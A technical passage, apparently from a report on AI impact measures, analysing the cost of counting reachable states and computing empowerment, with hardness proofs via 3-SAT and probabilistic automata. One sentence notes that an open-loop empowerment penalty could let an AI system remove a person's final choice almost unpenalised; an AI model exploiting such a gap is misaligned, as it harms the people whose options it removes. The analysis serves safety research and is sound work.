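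Approximate methods use random constraints to avoid listing every state. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the leading program, ApproxMC. It picks a random subset of the end-state variables and tosses a coin to decide whether the number of variables in the subset that are on must be even or odd. Each end state has a 1/2 chance of meeting this constraint, so each new constraint removes about half of the remaining states. ApproxMC searches for a number of constraints that leaves few enough states for the solver to list. It then estimates the total by doubling the number of listed states once for each constraint.

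Suppose 2⁶⁰ door settings are reachable. After 55 random constraints, about 2⁵ = 32 should be left. If the solver finds 35, the estimate is 35 · 2⁵⁵, which is about 9% too high. Large errors are rare because any two settings meet a random constraint independently, so the variance of the number of settings left is no greater than its mean. With a mean of 32, by Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the count is off by more than 16 is at most 32/16², or 1/8. Repeating the procedure and taking the median makes an error that large much less likely.

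The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count. The number of solver calls grows in proportion to 1/ε², log(1/δ), and the logarithm of the number of end-state variables. By Tan and colleagues' formula, the solver must list up to about 60 states per round for a factor of two, and up to about 1,300 for a factor of 1.1. If two counts are each within a factor of 1.1, their logarithms are each within about 0.14 bits of the true values, so an option-impact measure that subtracts one logarithm from the other is off by at most about 0.28 bits.

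Köbler and colleagues had already shown that this kind of hashing can approximate any span-P function, given a way to answer questions in NP. Approximate counting is therefore not much harder when paths overlap.

The guarantee covers the error but not the running time. Each call to the solver is an NP-complete problem, and when the last step is a gate, the solver has to find a setting that satisfies the formula. The constraints make this harder because each involves about half of the end-state variables. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) notes that sparser constraints are shorter but give a weaker guarantee.

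This approach is also limited for relative reachability, which counts the states that an action puts out of reach. Counting them directly requires a formula stating that no sequence of actions leads to them, but an ordinary solver can only search for a sequence that does. If the action opens up no new states, the number of states reachable after it can instead be subtracted from the number reachable without it, but errors in the two counts can hide a small loss, as they can with Cohen's method.

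Security analysts use such counts to measure a quantity very close to empowerment in a deterministic world. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) explains that the most information a function can leak is the logarithm of the number of its distinct outputs. It reports that analysts have applied this to programs with tens of thousands of lines of C code. *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (2025) counts the values that an attacker can make a variable take. In that work, exact counters sometimes failed even on trivial examples, while ApproxMC was efficient.

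Software errors also matter if a safety measure depends on the result. Tan and colleagues wrote a computer-checked proof of ApproxMC's guarantee and a program that verifies individual runs. In the process, they found and fixed a bug in the solver, a slight bias in the random bits and minor flaws in the published analysis. Their checker fully verified 84.7% of the runs for which it received a certificate, with the same time and memory limits as ApproxMC.

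### Estimating counts with random walks

A solver needs the whole environment as one formula, which can be very difficult to produce for large software. *State Space Estimation for DPOR-Based Model Checkers* (Balasubramanian, Khoshechin Jorshari et al., 2026) uses sampling instead. It studies programs in which several threads run at once and share memory. A scheduler decides which thread takes the next step, so the scheduler corresponds to the agent and its schedule to the action sequence. Two schedules count as the same behaviour if one can be turned into the other by swapping neighbouring steps that do not affect each other, such as two reads of the same variable. The problem is to count the different behaviours of a program whose runs have bounded length.

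Counting the distinct behaviours of a concurrent program is #P-complete, even with only two threads. The proof turns a formula into two programs. In the first, each setting of the variables that satisfies the formula produces one behaviour, and every other setting produces two. In the second, every setting produces two. Both programs also have the same number of irrelevant behaviours, so the second count minus the first is the number of satisfying settings. An option-impact measure also subtracts one count from another, and this proof shows that such a difference can be #P-hard to compute. Counting behaviours is in #P, not just span-P, because a machine can quickly check whether a schedule is the standard one for its behaviour.

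The proof that estimating is hard resembles the gate example. A thread reads a setting of the variables and, if the setting satisfies the formula, makes many extra reads. Each extra read can come before or after another thread's write, so the extra reads multiply the number of behaviours. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within any subexponential factor, unless such algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

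Their own estimator gives no such guarantee. It builds on Donald Knuth's 1975 method for estimating the number of leaves on a tree. A walk starts at the root and picks a branch at random at each fork until it reaches a leaf. The estimate is the product of the numbers of branches at those forks. For example, a walk through forks with 2, 3 and 2 branches gives an estimate of 12. The chance of ending at that leaf is 1/12, so the leaf, like every other, contributes exactly 1 to the average. The average over many walks therefore approaches the number of leaves.

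If paths merge, the method counts an end state once for every path to it. Leonard Pitt's correction divides by the number of ways into each state on the walk, which makes the average correct, but individual results vary widely. When one thread makes one read and another makes two, there is only one behaviour, but the corrected walks return 0.5, 1 or 2. The variance grows exponentially with the number of reads.

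Balasubramanian and colleagues avoided paths that merge by using TRUST, an existing search algorithm that reaches each behaviour in exactly one way. Its search forms a tree, so Knuth's method applies. Some branches are much longer than others, and a single walk rarely reaches the end of a long one, so their program follows up to 20 partial walks at once.

The tests covered 14 kinds of program at three sizes each. In 30 of these 42 cases, an exhaustive search finished within an hour and gave the true number of behaviours. The estimator ran five times on each case. After one minute, 99 of the 150 estimates for those 30 cases were within 20% of the true count, and after five minutes 113 were. The exhaustive search took 27 minutes to count one program's roughly 705,000 behaviours. The five-minute estimates for that program averaged 702,000. For another program with about 86,000 behaviours, they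 averaged 121,000, which is 40% too high.

These counts are tiny compared with 2¹⁰⁰, and the largest that the researchers could check was about 1.7 million. For a program with an estimated 300 million behaviours, the standard deviation of the five-minute estimates was larger than their average. Even close agreement between runs would be weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. If only one setting in 2¹⁰⁰ satisfied the formula in the hardness proof, random walks would almost certainly miss it, and every run could give an estimate that is far too low. Using random walks instead of hashing therefore makes the running time predictable but leaves the error unknown.

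Balasubramanian and colleagues also describe an algorithm that limits both. Its running time is proportional to the square root of the search tree's largest possible size, times a polynomial. If there are few behaviours, it finds them all by binary search, and if there are many, random samples hit them often enough for a reliable estimate. For a tree with 2¹⁰⁰ possible positions, the square root is about 10¹⁵. The researchers did not implement the algorithm because the polynomial is roughly the sixth power of the program's length.

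## Empowerment over n steps, computed with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

In a deterministic environment, an agent's n-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes it can produce in n steps. A simple search can count these quickly if the environment's states and transitions are listed explicitly. If actions can have random results, as when a key may fail to turn, empowerment is instead the capacity of a noisy channel from action sequences to outcomes. The standard method for computing this capacity, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, goes through every sequence of n actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with n. Computing empowerment with random results is NP-hard, even if the states and transitions are listed and the agent can see the final state.

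### The definition

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, introduced the formal definition behind the signalling game. The message is a sequence a of n actions, and the agent itself receives it as y, the sensor reading after the last action. The starting state and the rules of the environment determine p(y | a), the probability of each reading after each sequence. Empowerment is then

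E = max Σₐ p(a) · d(a), with d(a) = Σ_y p(y | a) · log₂( p(y | a) / q(y) )

The maximum is over all probability distributions p on the sequences, and q(y) = Σₐ p(a) · p(y | a) is the overall probability of the reading y. The number d(a) measures, in bits, how much the distribution of readings after sequence a differs from the overall distribution q. If all sequences lead to the same distribution of readings, every d(a) is zero and so is the empowerment.

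The distribution p describes what the agent could do, and even an agent that seeks high empowerment need not act according to it (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013, *Empowerment*). The agent also commits to the whole sequence before it starts, selecting its actions "blindly" (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008, *Keep Your Options Open*). This open-loop assumption lets a program treat each sequence as a single action, so ordinary methods for computing channel capacity apply. Recent work such as *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) uses the same definition.

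The maximisation takes the most computation. Giving every sequence the same probability avoids it, but *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) shows that this can underestimate empowerment. If 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another, equal probabilities give only about 0.08 bits of information about the action from the final state. The maximisation gives the odd action a probability of 1/2, which yields 1 bit, matching the agent's two distinct options.

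Longer horizons make this worse because many long sequences end in the same trap. In a three-state example by Jung and colleagues, the value computed with equal probabilities falls from about 0.95 bits at two steps to 0.46 at five, while empowerment falls only from 1.12 bits to 1.01.

### Two iterations by hand

Suppose the person behind the locked door has a key so worn that it opens the lock only half the time. They can wait or turn the key once, and then they look at the door.

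| | Door closed | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 |
| Turn the key | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut independently published the standard algorithm for the capacity of such a channel in 1972. It starts by giving every input the same probability. In each iteration, it computes d(a) for every input and then applies the update

new p(a) = p(a) · 2^d(a) / z

where z is the sum of p(a) · 2^d(a) over all inputs, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Inputs that produce more distinctive readings gain probability.

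When waiting and turning the key are equally likely, the door ends up closed with probability 3/4 and open with probability 1/4. For waiting, d is log₂(1 / (3/4)), or about 0.415. For turning the key, it is ½ · log₂((1/2) / (3/4)) + ½ · log₂((1/2) / (1/4)), or about 0.208. Multiplying each probability of 0.5 by 2^d gives 0.667 and 0.577, which add up to 1.244. Dividing by this sum gives new probabilities of 0.536 for waiting and 0.464 for turning the key.

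In the second iteration, the door opens with probability 0.232, so d is 0.381 for waiting and 0.244 for turning the key. The products are now 0.698 and 0.550, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.559 and 0.441.

| | p(wait) | p(turn) | d(wait) | d(turn) | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| After 1 iteration | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
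| After 2 iterations | 0.559 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The person's one-step empowerment is therefore about 0.32 bits. Counting the reachable states would give 1 bit, as it would for a perfect key.

The table also bounds the error. The information in the last column is never more than the empowerment, and the largest d in a row is never less. The second bound holds because averaging d(a) with the best possible probabilities gives at least the empowerment, whatever q is, and an average cannot exceed the largest value. After two iterations, the empowerment is therefore between 0.320 and 0.359 bits. A program can iterate until the two bounds are as close as its user wants.

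### How many iterations, and what each one costs

Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis (2024), in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm*, retell Arimoto's argument that the method converges. Let p* be a distribution that achieves the capacity. With m inputs, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p* to the current distribution p, Σₐ p*(a) · log₂( p*(a) / p(a) ), is at most log₂ m at the start. Each iteration reduces this divergence by at least the error that remains afterwards. While the error is above ε, each iteration therefore reduces the divergence by more than ε, which can happen at most log₂(m)/ε times.

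With |A| actions available at each step, there are m = |A|ⁿ sequences of n actions. Since log₂ m = n · log₂ |A|, the limit on the number of iterations grows only linearly with n. For five actions and an error of 0.01 bits, the limit is about 1,160 iterations at n = 5 and 2,320 at n = 10. Fasoulakis and colleagues also state a bound for fixed ε that grows only with log(log(m)/ε).

The main difficulty, which neither bound addresses, is that every iteration goes through a table with |A|ⁿ rows and one column for each possible reading. The following figures are for an agent that can stay put or move in four directions on an open grid, and whose moves sometimes fail. It can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. The times are for a single starting state on a machine that handles a billion table entries per second.

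| Steps | Sequences | Reachable cells | One iteration | 50 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 0.0002 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 10 | about 9.8 million | 221 | 2.2 seconds | 1.8 minutes |
| 20 | about 9.5 × 10¹³ | 841 | 2.5 years | 127 years |

A program that plans for rewards avoids such a table by working backwards one step at a time, as in the recursion for the reachability value. Empowerment has no such recursion, because the information from each step cannot simply be added to get the total. In an example from *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice. Its sensor shows 0 after the first choice, and after the second it shows 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they are the same. The first reading carries no information about the first choice. If the first choice was random and the agent has not kept track of it, the second reading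 carries no information about the second choice either. But the two choices together determine the final reading, so the two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

### The horizons used in practice

Most published experiments stop at about five steps. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi with six actions and 500 states, and typically used three or five steps in their other experiments. In *Empowerment*, a companion to their first paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used Blahut's algorithm to compute four-step empowerment to within 0.0001 bits. They used it to score sensor designs in a simulated evolution that could produce 25 new designs in each of 1,000 generations, so each score had to be quick to compute. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) used five steps with up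 to nine actions, or at most 59,049 action sequences. They kept the horizon short to make the calculation tractable, although the algorithm converged in three or four iterations.

*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses three steps in its example and says that the exponential growth limits empowerment to short scales. Studies that reach longer horizons avoid the full calculation. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) mentions earlier work that reached 15 steps with 12 actions by evaluating only a random sample of the about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ possible sequences.

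If the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm starts from only a sample of the action sequences, it computes the empowerment of an agent limited to those sequences, which may be much lower than the true value. Each update multiplies a sequence's probability by a positive number, so a sequence that starts with probability zero stays at zero.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) shows how a short horizon can affect behaviour. Its agent lives on a 5 × 5 grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. Food comes and goes, and the agent can only tell whether a source has any by standing on it. The agent's state combines its position (25 cells), its energy (30 levels above zero) and its beliefs about the two sources (121 combinations), which gives 90,750 states. The program evaluated all 3,125 five-step action sequences in each state, about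 280 million in total, and typically ran about 50 iterations.

The two food sources are eight steps apart, so an agent at one of them could not take the other into account. It explored a little but stayed near one source. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote attribute this to the horizon. They did not try a ten-step horizon because it would have required too much computation, over 3,000 times as much for the sequences alone. An impact penalty with a five-step horizon would likewise not count a locked door that a person needs six steps to reach.

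### A fast method for listed worlds without chance

If a listed environment is deterministic, a program can compute n-step empowerment without enumerating every action sequence. It starts with the set containing only the current state and replaces it n times with the set of all states reachable from it in one action. The final set contains every state the agent can be in after exactly n steps. The empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct sensor readings in these states.

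The program looks up each state's transitions at most once per step, so the time is at most proportional to n times the number of transitions in the environment. On an open grid with five actions and no failed moves, 20 steps take 26,700 lookups, while listing every action sequence would mean going through 95 trillion of them. The method works because two sequences that lead to the same state are interchangeable from then on, so the program needs to keep that state only once.

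A program that recognises when it has returned to a state does not have to check every action sequence in a deterministic environment. Salge and colleagues wrote in their 2014 paper that every sequence has to be checked even in this case, and *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* likewise gives 5ⁿ sequences for five actions. These statements apply to a program that simulates each sequence separately.

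This kind of count depends on what the sensor shows. In the first experiments by Klyubin and colleagues, an agent on an open grid had a five-step empowerment of log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. A box that the agent could not move lowered this to as little as 5.86 bits nearby, because it put a few cells out of reach. A box that the agent could push raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could also control where the box ended up. If the sensor did not show the pushable box, the empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. A program can handle such a limited sensor by searching the full states and applying the sensor only at the end.

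When the environment is described by rules, the sets of states may be exponentially large. The problem is then hard even if the environment is deterministic, as the gate that depends on a formula shows.

### Why the method fails with chance

When actions have random results, each sequence of actions leads to a probability distribution over states. A program can still merge two sequences, but only if they lead to the same distribution.

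On an open grid where moves fail with the same probability everywhere, the distribution of the agent's final position depends only on how often it chose each action, not on the order. For 20 steps and five actions, there are only 10,626 such combinations, so an iteration of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm would take about 0.009 seconds instead of 2.5 years. Walls can make the order matter, because going up and then right may be possible where going right and then up is not.

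In other environments, almost no action sequences merge, even if there are only two states. Suppose a lamp is initially off and an agent has one button to switch it on and another to switch it off, each of which works half of the time. If the lamp is on with probability x, pressing "on" changes x to x/2 + 1/2, and pressing "off" changes it to x/2. Each press therefore adds a digit at the front of the binary expansion of x, 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", so all 2ⁿ sequences of n presses lead to different probabilities.

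The lamp's empowerment is nevertheless easy to compute, because only two action sequences matter. Pressing "on" every time gives the highest probability that the lamp is on, and pressing "off" every time gives the lowest. Every other sequence has the same effect as a random choice between these two, so the agent gains nothing by using it.

In general, if there are k possible readings, at most k action sequences are needed to achieve the full empowerment. Most of the table's |A|ⁿ rows are therefore unnecessary, but a program has to find the few that matter.

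### A reduction from 3-SAT

Finding those rows is NP-hard. The following proof was worked out for this report rather than taken from a paper. Its main device, drawing a clause at random, has long been used to study planning without observations, which Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved NP-complete for finite horizons in 1987.

The proof turns a 3-SAT formula with v variables and m clauses into a listed environment with two actions, 0 and 1. The agent goes through R rounds.

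- At the start of a round, the environment draws one of the m clauses at random, whatever the agent does.
- The agent's next v actions give a value to each variable in turn. The environment keeps track of whether these values have made the drawn clause true.
- If the clause is still false at the end of the round, the agent moves to a state called "fail" and stays there. Otherwise, it goes on to the next round.

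An agent that survives all R rounds takes one more action, which leads to the state "zero" or the state "one". The sensor shows the final state, so there are three possible readings.

The environment is small enough to list. A state only has to record the round, the drawn clause, how many variables have values, and whether the clause is true yet, so there are fewer than 2Rmv + R + 4 states. The horizon is n = R(v + 1) + 1, since each round takes one step for the draw and v steps for the values.

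If some assignment satisfies the formula, the agent can encode it in its actions in every round. It then survives whichever clauses the environment draws, and its last action determines whether it ends in "zero" or "one". Choosing the two corresponding action sequences with equal probability sends one bit, so the empowerment is at least 1 bit.

If no assignment satisfies the formula, every assignment leaves at least one clause false. The agent fixed its actions in advance and cannot adapt them to the clause, so it fails each round with probability at least 1/m. It may use a different assignment in each round, but this does not help. The environment draws each clause independently, so every sequence survives all the rounds with a probability of at most

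δ = (1 − 1/m)^R

The final reading shows whether the agent survived and, if it did, the last action. The probability of survival is at most δ, so if δ is no more than 1/2, learning whether the agent survived contributes at most h(δ) bits. Here h(δ) = −δ · log₂ δ − (1 − δ) · log₂(1 − δ) is the *binary entropy*, the average information in a yes-or-no outcome with probability δ. The last action contributes at most one bit, and only if the agent survived, so it adds at most δ bits on average. The empowerment is therefore at most h(δ) + δ bits.

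With R = 5m rounds, δ is below e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, whatever the size of the formula, and the bound is about 0.065 bits. An algorithm that computed empowerment with an error of less than 0.46 bits could distinguish this bound from 1 bit, and so decide whether the formula is satisfiable. Because the environment and the horizon are both polynomial in the size of the formula, no such algorithm can run in polynomial time unless P = NP.

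For example, three variables give eight possible clauses that contain all of them. Each of the eight assignments makes exactly one of these clauses false, so a formula with all eight is unsatisfiable. With 40 rounds, the environment has 1,644 states and a horizon of 161 steps. The chance of surviving is (7/8)⁴⁰, or about 0.0048, and doesn't depend on the sequence, so the empowerment is exactly (7/8)⁴⁰ bits. If one clause is removed, exactly one assignment satisfies the formula. An agent can then reach "zero" or "one" with certainty, and can reach "fail" almost certainly by entering a wrong assignment in every round. With three outcomes it can choose between almost reliably, its empowerment rises to almost log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

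A larger final choice makes even rough estimates hard, as extra free bits do in the gate example. Suppose a survivor chooses among K end states instead of two, where K is about as large as the number of other states in the rounds. The choice takes about log₂ K further steps. The empowerment is then at least log₂ K if the formula is satisfiable, and at most h(δ) + δ · log₂ K if it is not. In a world with N states, empowerment always lies between 0 and log₂ N, so guessing the middle of this range gives an error of at most 50% of log₂ N. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below 45% of log₂ N.

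The proof does not rule out a method much faster than the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, as long as that method is not polynomial in the worst case. The horizon is about 5mv steps, so trying all 2^v assignments takes far less time than going through all 2ⁿ sequences.

If the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the environment, deciding whether empowerment is above one threshold or below a slightly lower one is in NP. With k possible readings, k action sequences are enough to achieve the empowerment, so those sequences and their probabilities form a short certificate that it is high. A program can check the certificate by computing the distribution over states step by step for each sequence, and then the mutual information between sequences and readings. This bound does not cover unlimited horizons. Estimators that do not guarantee accuracy can be much faster.

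### An agent that can look

The hardness in this proof depends on the agent choosing its actions without observing the state, even though the environment is an ordinary, fully observable MDP. An agent that could observe the state would see which clause the environment had drawn, make one of its three parts true, and survive every round. It could then always choose freely between "zero" and "one", whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

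Salge, Glackin and Polani expected in 2013 that letting the agent react would make little difference in most scenarios and would take much more computation, though they mention an example by Philippe Capdepuy in which feedback increases empowerment. The difference is large in the eight-clause environment, where open-loop empowerment is 0.0048 bits and an agent that can look has at least 1 bit. A safety measure based on open-loop empowerment would be close to zero for a person in this position, so an AI system could take away the person's final choice with almost no penalty.

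## Reaching a goal when the state is hidden: why no algorithm can compute the probability

The eight-clause environment is easy for an agent that can see the state. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 2003 that if the state is hidden and the agent may take any number of steps, no algorithm can compute the reachability value of every listed POMDP.

Approximating the probability is impossible too. As Fijalkow and colleagues state the result, no algorithm can separate POMDPs with a value above 2/3 from those with a value below 1/3, even if every input belongs to one of these two groups. The proof also shows that no algorithm can guarantee any fixed error bound below 1/2. A program that always answers "1/2" is never off by more than 1/2, so no algorithm has a better worst-case bound than this program.

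Condon and Lipton proved the central step in *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs* (1989). The account below mostly follows the version with concrete numbers in Rote's *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (2024).

### An agent that observes nothing

The theorem holds even for agents that observe nothing. Suppose the person in the office is in the dark and cannot tell whether any move has worked. They have no observations to react to, so their policy is a list of actions fixed in advance.

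A *probabilistic finite automaton* (PFA) is a POMDP of this kind, described as a machine with finitely many states that reads a word one symbol at a time. The symbols correspond to the agent's actions and the word to its plan. The current state and the symbol determine the probability of each possible next state. Some states are accepting, and a word's *acceptance probability* is the probability that the automaton is in an accepting state after reading the last symbol.

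The *emptiness problem* asks whether any word has an acceptance probability above a given threshold λ. In symbols, the question is whether some sequence of matrices satisfies

π · M₁ · M₂ · … · Mₘ · f > λ

Here π is the starting distribution over the states, each M is the table of transition probabilities for one symbol, and f has a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other state. Computing this product for one word is easy, but there are infinitely many words, and they may lead to infinitely many different distributions, as with the lamp whose two buttons each work half the time.

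*Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017) defines the *value* of an automaton as the supremum of its acceptance probabilities, the smallest number that none of them exceeds. If the automaton never leaves an accepting state, this is the reachability value of the accepting states. An algorithm that approximated the reachability value of every POMDP would therefore approximate the value of every such automaton.

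### A computation written as a word

The proof shows that such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

The programs in the proof run on a *two-counter machine*, which has a finite set of control states and two counters that hold non-negative whole numbers. At each step it tests which counters are zero, changes each counter by at most one, and moves to a new control state. Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that these machines can carry out any computation, partly because a single counter can store several numbers a, b, c and d as 2ᵃ · 3ᵇ · 5ᶜ · 7ᵈ. No algorithm can decide for every two-counter machine whether it halts when both counters start at zero.

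Here is a small machine that does halt. In control state P it adds one to the left counter and moves to Q. In Q it does the same and moves to R. In R, if the left counter is above zero, it moves one unit from the left counter to the right and stays in R. If the left counter is zero, it moves to H and halts. Its complete run, written as a word, is

xyP xxyQ xxxyR xxyyR xyyyR xyyyH

Each group describes one moment. A left counter of k appears as k + 1 x's and a right counter of k as k + 1 y's, followed by the control state. (The extra letter ensures that even a counter at zero has something to count.)

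An automaton with fixed memory can check most of such a record. It can check that both counters start at zero, that the record ends in H, and that each change of control state follows the rules, since a single x shows that the left counter is zero. But it cannot reliably check that the counters change correctly, because they may grow larger than any fixed memory can hold.

Now suppose that in state R the machine leaves the left counter unchanged, so the counter stays at two and the machine never halts. Any record that ends in H must contain a false step, such as a jump from three x's to one. The automaton detects such errors by tossing coins.

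### Comparing two numbers by tossing coins

Rūsiņš Freivalds devised the test in 1981. The automaton, which has four fair coins, reads a block of i symbols and then a block of j symbols, and must decide whether i = j.

- It tosses the red coin twice for each symbol in the first block.
- It tosses the orange coin twice for each symbol in the second block.
- It tosses the blue coin and the green coin once each for every symbol in either block.

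A coin is *lucky* if it comes up heads every time. If the red or the orange coin is lucky and neither blue nor green is, the result is "different". If blue or green is lucky and neither red nor orange is, the result is "same". In all other cases there is no result. The automaton only has to store which coins have come up tails, so the test needs very little memory however long the blocks are.

When i = j, the automaton tosses all four coins equally often, so "same" and "different" are equally likely. When i and j differ, twice the smaller number is less than i + j, so either the red or the orange coin is tossed fewer times than the blue or the green coin and is more likely to be lucky. The following figures compare two blocks of two symbols with blocks of one and three.

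| | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses of the red coin | 4 | 2 |
| Tosses of the orange coin | 4 | 6 |
| Tosses of the blue coin | 4 | 4 |
| Tosses of the green coin | 4 | 4 |
| Probability of "different" | 0.106 | 0.230 |
| Probability of "same" | 0.106 | 0.089 |

For one and three, "different" is about 2.6 times as likely as "same". The proof needs a larger factor, so the automaton also keeps track of i − j modulo 12. If the remainder is not zero, the numbers must differ, and the result is "different". Unequal numbers therefore reach the coin tosses only if they differ by a multiple of 12, and then the imbalance is large. Rote's example has blocks of 10 and 22. The red coin is tossed 20 times and has a chance of about one in a million of being lucky. The blue and green coins are tossed 32 times each, and the chance that at least one of them is lucky is less than one in two billion.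 "Different" is therefore at least 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as likely as "same", and this bound holds for every pair of unequal numbers.

To check that a counter has gone up by one, the automaton counts one extra symbol in the earlier block before comparing it with the later one. If the counter should have gone down by one, the automaton leaves out one symbol from the earlier block instead.

### From one comparison to a whole run

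A run with m steps needs 2m comparisons, one for each counter at each step. The automaton uses separate coins for each comparison, and at most four comparisons are in progress at once. It marks the record "correct" if every comparison gives "same", and "incorrect" if every comparison gives "different". Otherwise it leaves the record unmarked.

A true run is equally likely to be marked "correct" or "incorrect". A false run has at least one comparison between unequal numbers, and that comparison is at least 2,048 times as likely to give "different" as "same". No comparison is more likely to give "same" than "different", so a false run is at least 2,048 times as likely to be marked "incorrect" as "correct".

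Either mark is extremely rare. For the five-step run above, the probability of "correct" is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The word therefore has to repeat the record many times, and the automaton tests each copy afresh. It accepts as soon as one copy is marked "correct". It rejects if, before that, ten copies are marked "incorrect", the word ends, or a copy breaks one of the rules it can check with a fixed amount of memory.

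Suppose the machine halts. A word that repeats its true run fails if ten "incorrect" marks come before the first "correct" one. The probability of this is at most 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. The word also fails if it ends too soon, but adding copies of the run can make this arbitrarily unlikely. For the five-step run, 40 billion copies give an acceptance probability above 0.99.

Now suppose the machine never halts. Then every record that ends in H is false. Condon and Lipton stress that the word can "cheat" differently in each copy, but this makes no difference because each copy is tested separately. Any mark a copy gets is "incorrect" with probability at least 2,048/2,049. The probability of ten "incorrect" marks in a row is therefore at least 0.995, so no word has an acceptance probability above 0.005.

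The automaton's value is therefore above 0.99 if the machine halts and at most 0.005 if it does not. A program can construct the automaton from the machine's rules. An algorithm that always estimated the reachability value to within 0.4 would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

### How wide the gap can be

The constants 10 and 12 can be changed. Suppose the automaton waits for K "incorrect" marks and compares numbers modulo G. If the machine halts, the automaton accepts a suitable word with probability arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/2ᴷ. If the machine does not halt, it rejects every word with probability at least (1 − 1/2^(G−1))ᴷ. With K = 20 and G = 26, the value is above 0.999999 if the machine halts and below 0.000001 if it does not. For every ε > 0, some choice of K and G puts the value above 1 − ε or below ε, and no algorithm can decide which, so the theorem excludes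 every guaranteed error below 1/2.

The gap is guaranteed only for the best word. When the machine halts, some words have acceptance probabilities near 1/2, such as those that repeat the true run slightly too few times.

Rote proves that the emptiness problem stays undecidable even when there are only two symbols and every transition probability is 0, 1/2 or 1. In POMDP terms, the agent has two actions, and the only randomness comes from fair coin tosses.

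The plans are extraordinarily long, however. Rote roughly estimates that a run of m steps needs about 5 · 4^(m²) copies. Two-counter machines also compute very slowly, so the number of copies grows triply exponentially with the running time of an ordinary program. No agent could carry out a plan this long, so the theorem is about the reachability value as mathematicians define it, with no limit on time.

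### Automata with few states

The automaton in this proof may be very large. Rote needed 173 states just to compare two numbers, and the total depends on the size of the two-counter machine. An older kind of proof gives much smaller automata.

Michael Rabin introduced probabilistic automata in 1963, and Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved in 1969 that their emptiness problem is undecidable. Azaria Paz included the proof by Nasu and Honda in a 1971 textbook, and most later authors, including Fijalkow, credit the result to Paz. Rote traced it to Nasu and Honda and also recovered a largely forgotten 1981 proof by Volker Claus.

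These proofs start from *Post's Correspondence Problem*. Given a list of pairs of words, the task is to choose a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, so that joining the first words gives the same result as joining the second words. For example, the pairs (1, 101) and (011, 1), taken in that order, give 1011 both times. No algorithm can decide for every list of pairs whether a solution exists.

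An automaton can store such words as the binary digits of a probability, like the presses of the lamp's two unreliable buttons. It can keep two records of this kind, one for the first words and one for the second, although it has only a handful of states. In the version that Fijalkow presents, the automaton accepts with probability

A = ½ · b₁ + ½ · (1 − b₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the two joined words read as binary fractions. This is exactly 1/2 when the fractions are equal. For the solution above, both are 11/16, so A = 1/2. For the first pair alone, they are 1/2 and 5/8, and A = 7/16. A second construction turns this into a threshold question. It runs one copy of the automaton beside another with accepting and non-accepting states exchanged, and accepts if both do, which has probability A · (1 − A). This product reaches 1/4 only when A = 1/2. A small technical adjustment is necessary because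 final zeros do not change a binary fraction.

Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, reduces the number of states to seven, using an automaton with a threshold of 1/7. The automaton tests the squared difference between two fractions. It needs six states to track the fractions, their squares, their product and a constant, and a seventh to make the numbers add up to proper probabilities.

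All the transition probabilities of this seven-state automaton are fixed, and only the starting distribution varies. The construction uses seven word pairs for which Post's problem is undecidable even though only one word in the first pair changes from case to case. That pair has to come first in any solution, so Rote builds it into the starting distribution and turns the other six pairs into six fixed symbols. (The paper's abstract lists five symbols, but the theorem and its proof use six.) If states may have fractional outputs instead of either accepting or not, six states and five fixed symbols are enough.

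The result extends to POMDPs if we add a "stop" action that sends the agent to a goal from the accepting state and to a dead end from all others. This gives a single POMDP with nine states and seven actions, in which only the agent's initial belief varies. No algorithm can decide for every initial belief whether the reachability value is above 1/7, and no amount of studying the environment in advance would yield a general method.

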